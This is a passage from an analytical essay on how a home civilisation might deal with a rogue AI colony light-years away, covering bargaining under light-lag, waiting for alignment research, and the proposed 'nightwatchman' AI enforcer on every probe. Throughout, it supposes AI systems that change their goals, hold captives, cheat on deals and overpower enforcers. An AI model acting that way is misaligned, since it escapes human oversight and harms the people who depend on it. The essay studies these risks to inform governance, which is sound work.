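Retaliation also involves some delegation. If the colony destroyed home, a machine might have to decide that home was gone and fire the remaining weapons. A mistake would start the war the weapons were meant to prevent. Still, this is a single decision that few events could trigger, and home could require several independent signs of its destruction before the machine could act.

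Bargaining with the colony would let home make more of its decisions itself than sending a fleet would. Home could offer to leave the colony alone if the colony stayed in one system and freed its captives, and perhaps to trade scientific results by radio. Forethought worries that light-lag makes cheating worthwhile. In its example, a partner in the Andromeda galaxy could break a deal with Earth and benefit for two million years before anyone on Earth found out.

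At ten light-years, the temptation to cheat is more modest. Suppose the colony gains a steady benefit from trade, and cheating doubles that benefit for the time light takes to travel home and back, after which home stops trading and the colony gets nothing. Cheating is worthwhile only if more than half the total value of trading honestly forever would come during that time. If the colony discounts future benefits by 1% a year, this is true only beyond about 35 light-years. At 5% a year, it is true beyond about seven. So a patient colony might keep a deal that an impatient one would break, and AI systems could be very patient.

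This reasoning works for a continuing trade, but less well for a promise not to launch probes, which the colony may need to break only once. Home would also have trouble checking on captives because, as Forethought notes, computers running copies of a person look much the same from space as computers running something else. Home could ask the colony to admit an inspector, but the inspector would depend on the colony's goodwill to survive.

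Talking to the colony also has risks. Cirkovic argues that dangerous ideas would be easier to spread by radio than by warship. He offers this as a reason to expect fewer wars, but it also implies that a persuasive colony could do harm without leaving its star. Home might want a small group to read the colony's messages first.

If people at home want to judge the colony's reply to an offer themselves, they have to wait for it before launching a fleet. If they instead sent both at once to save time, an offer to a colony ten light-years away would arrive in year 10. The reply would reach home in year 20, just as a fleet flying at half the speed of light reached the colony. A recall order would have to leave home by year 10 to reach the fleet before it arrived. The fleet would hear the colony's reply in about year 13, so it would have to decide for itself whether the colony had accepted.

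### Waiting for better alignment methods

Waiting is sensible if research makes the fleet safer faster than the colony gets out of reach. In the original example, suppose a rogue fleet would do 500 units of harm, so the expected harm, qR, is 50. If research halves q every ten years, waiting a decade reduces that expected harm by 25 units. But if each decade also adds 20 percentage points to the chance that the colony has spread, waiting reduces the expected benefit of destroying the colony by 14 of its 70 units. A second decade would reduce the expected harm by only 12.5 units and the expected benefit by another 14. Home should therefore wait about ten years and then launch, assuming the campaign still passes the rule.

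If engines improve, home could wait some years before launching without delaying the fleet's arrival. A fleet launched now at half the speed of light would arrive in year 20. If home spent eight years developing a fleet that could fly at 0.9c, the new one would arrive in year 19. Its recall window after launch would be much shorter, but the deadline for calling off the attack would only move from year 10 to year 9, because the last order that can reach either fleet by its arrival leaves home ten years earlier. For eight of those nine years, the faster fleet would still be at home, where engineers could examine it and switch it off. The colony would also get less warning, because it couldn't see the launch until year 18.

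Waiting only helps if somebody uses the time well. People at home might stop thinking about a threat that never seems to get closer, or each government might leave the decision to the next. Setting a date to reconsider would be better than promising to wait until AI is safe, because nobody may ever feel able to say that it is.

### The rogue AI has to delegate too

If the colony's AI expanded, it would face the same problem as the home system. To settle another star, it has to send a probe capable of running an industrial economy, and it can't supervise that probe from light-years away. If the AI on board changed its goals, it could build its own defences before the parent colony learned of the rebellion. Any force sent to retake the system would have to brake on arrival, in full view of an enemy with a whole star's resources.

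A rogue AI that understands its own probes could rebel might decide not to expand, or might use probes too simple to rebel. Either choice would make leaving it alone much safer. But unlike people at home, the AI can send copies of itself.

Copies of the same program might not need a chain of command, because each can work out what the others would do and choose a plan that suits them all without exchanging messages. Error correction could stop the program from changing by accident. If small differences still appeared, the copies could settle them by bargaining, since each could predict what the others would accept.

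The argument works best while the copies remain nearly identical. Two copies of a program can reach different conclusions when they receive different information, as a colony around another star will. The copies could compare notes regularly, but this becomes slow over long distances. They could also freeze their values, but that may make them worse at coping with surprises. Identical copies also share weaknesses, so an argument that persuades one copy to switch sides could persuade them all.

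Home's best plan depends on how well the copies coordinate. If they coordinate well, a bargain with one might bind the rest, but defeating one would still leave a united enemy. If they don't, expansion could create rivals that keep each other in check, though home would have to negotiate with each separately.

If people at home ever learn to make digital copies of their leaders, they could put those copies in command of the fleet. The copies would start with the same values as the originals, then spend decades travelling and fighting while the originals stayed at home and perhaps changed their minds about the war.

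### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's nightwatchman proposal, published in August 2026, aims to ensure that no colony goes rogue by putting an AI enforcer on every probe that leaves the solar system. If it succeeded, none of these options would be needed.

The essay takes the idea from a passing remark in the space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended rather than predicted scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the scenario's writers don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but hope to slow it down until the world is ready. The supplement suggests that a nightwatchman on each probe could stop new colonies from seizing others' resources.

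The earlier *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar system as the first thing people should do with AI if they can align it. Its writer later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been considering a very similar idea, under almost the same name, in 2022.

Forethought's nightwatchman would enforce three rules: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe, and don't create suffering on an astronomical scale. It would otherwise leave people to govern themselves. To do this, it would have to stay stronger than any potential challenger, so it would watch industrial growth and make sure that any new superintelligence in the system either shares its aims or can't interfere. It would let no probe leave without a copy of the nightwatchman on board, and would block wasteful races to claim new stars. It might also enforce contracts between star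 systems and perhaps collect taxes.

Staying stronger than the colonists takes constant attention. If the nightwatchman starts with ten times their industry and doubles it every 1.1 years, while they double theirs every year, they will overtake it in about 37 years. It therefore has to limit their growth or match it, and either would require it to do far more than quietly observe.

Forethought allows an exception for probes that travel very slowly or can't copy themselves, because they pose little threat. For everything else, it wants nightwatchmen so reliable that none is ever likely to fail. With a billion settled systems, each nightwatchman's chance of failing would have to be well under one in a billion. Demonstrating even a one-in-a-billion failure rate by testing would take about three billion trials without a failure. Forethought hopes instead to rely on backups, error correction and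 software mathematically proven correct. Such proofs can show that a program meets its specification, but people still have to write the right specification.

The essay raises serious objections to its own plan. The nightwatchmen could lock in a bad code, so the essay would delay departure until people had thought carefully about the rules. For example, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that the supplement's picture would turn the distribution of wealth before advanced AI into permanent property rights over cosmic resources. A nightwatchman that protected property would protect that inequality for as long as the nightwatchman lasted.

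Identical nightwatchmen could also share a bug, and each would be the strongest power in its system when the bug appeared. The third objection is that the nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility, which some people would consider a loss of freedom or privacy. Forethought replies that the closest surveillance need cover only the gravest dangers, not minor crimes such as small-scale tax evasion. It also says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only its narrow code.

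A nightwatchman would come too late for a colony that has already gone rogue. It works by being stronger than everyone else from the beginning, so one sent afterwards would have to defeat the colony first, just as a war fleet would. Forethought accepts that a rogue system might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that arrives late. Home could still put one on the war fleet to limit what the fleet builds, and require one on every future probe.

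Even before a launch, the plan only moves most of the alignment problem to a time and place where engineers can work on it. They can spend years testing a nightwatchman while no enemy grows stronger, and its job is narrower than winning a war. But it must stay loyal for as long as the colony lasts, while learning about new weapons and deciding which inventions are dangerous. A mistake in the nightwatchman could produce the sort of rogue colony it was meant to prevent.

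### An enforcer or shared norms

Jordan Stone has suggested two other ways to keep dangerous powers in check across a galaxy. In one, no civilisation may own more than a set amount of resources, perhaps a star system or a million of them, depending on how much energy the worst weapons require. An enforcer has more resources than anyone else and can eliminate those who exceed the limit. It would probably also have to monitor communications, since civilisations that each obey the limit could pool their resources.

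Stone acknowledges that the enforcer could become corrupt, suffer value drift or cause the catastrophe itself. The enforcer also has to decide where to keep its forces. If it kept them in one place, help could take centuries to arrive. If it divided them evenly among 100 stations, each would have only 1%, and a rogue colony might have to beat only the nearest. Each station would also need permission to fight without consulting the others. In effect, the enforcer would be a permanent version of the war fleet, with the same problem of trust.

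Stone's other scheme relies on shared norms. If one civilisation grew too powerful, its neighbours would join to contain it. No single enforcer could take over, but Stone thinks some of the billions of civilisations, with their many different values, would eventually ignore the limit.

Each neighbour might also leave the fighting to the others. Forethought expects nearby civilisations to prefer strengthening their own defences to fighting a distant aggressor. If an attack takes ten times the resources of a successful defence, ten equal neighbours would have to commit everything they had to defeat one colony. They could instead agree to destroy probes that enter their own systems. This would take far fewer resources, and they would have good reasons to do it anyway. It would leave the colony in place but might slow its spread.

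Stone also discusses monitors that only raise an alarm. They would need less power than a nightwatchman, so a faulty one would do less damage. But an alarm from ten light-years away would take ten years to arrive, and somebody would still have to decide whether to send a fleet.

### Whether expansion leads to war at all

Torres would rather not create distant colonies. In a paper that Philosophical Disquisitions discusses, Torres recommends choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and calls every second of delay in colonising space "immensely desirable". A rogue AI colony is an extreme case of the divergence that Torres fears, because its values may already differ from those at home on the day it is founded.

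Cirkovic rejects most of this. He traces aggression and territorial behaviour to biological evolution, and expects civilisations that have moved beyond biology to leave them behind. This is the least convincing part of his reply when applied to AI, because a system doesn't have to feel anger to take resources that somebody else needs. Cirkovic himself accepts that different goals can cause conflict. Competition between copies could also favour those that expand aggressively, even without inherited animal instincts.

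His argument about the difficulty of interstellar war is better. He thinks defenders would have an advantage of several orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and concentrating their forces, unless one side had far better technology. This makes an attack on home less likely to succeed, but it is also a reason not to send the fleet. An early strike on a half-built colony would fall under his exception, so the attacker could win.

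Cirkovic also objects that Torres treats all distances alike. He says that delays of minutes or hours within the solar system are trivial, and that delays of years or decades resemble those of ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. In his view, only delays of millennia or more would produce the consequences Torres fears. The comparison with empires seems too optimistic, since even Spain's letters to Manila took only a year or two. Gottlieb sets a much stricter limit, using Kevin Kohler's work on empires to put the edge of the governable universe at about six light-months. Kohler's limit of three months for a one-way message would put it at three light-months, but the nearest star is well beyond both distances.

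Some of Torres's weapons also look implausible. Cirkovic calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if all their mass were converted to energy. Home shouldn't give a threat on that scale much weight in its decision without evidence that somebody could build the weapon.

Cirkovic's strongest objection is political. Many people on Earth already have values that others find threatening, and technology may make people differ even more. If diversity justifies stopping space colonisation, it could also justify repression at home. Cirkovic argues that history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity, not from diversity. Home should take this objection seriously before calling a colony rogue merely because it has developed its own values. But the objection doesn't require home to tolerate a colony that tortures its captives,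 and a nightwatchman with a sufficiently narrow code wouldn't interfere with most differences.

Another view is that people will build aligned superintelligence before they settle other stars, and that it will solve these problems. Gottlieb thinks that superintelligence, if anyone builds it, is likely to come before or alongside space colonisation, and that a well-aligned one could reduce many of the dangers. If it came early enough, it might design a safe form of government for every colony before the first probe left.

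Stone agrees that AI alignment is the most useful thing to work on now, but thinks AI could speed up engineering enough to launch an interstellar mission before anyone has built superintelligence. A later, faster ship might catch the first one, though the first ship's settlers might not welcome an AI government. A rogue colony would mean that at least one launch had come too early, or that somebody had been wrong about which AI was aligned.

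After such a mistake, an aligned superintelligence at home could still help by estimating the colony's growth more accurately, negotiating more skilfully and designing a safer fleet. But its signals would still take ten years to cross ten light-years, and it would have to trust whatever it sent. People at home would also have to trust its advice about whether to go to war, having already been wrong about one AI.
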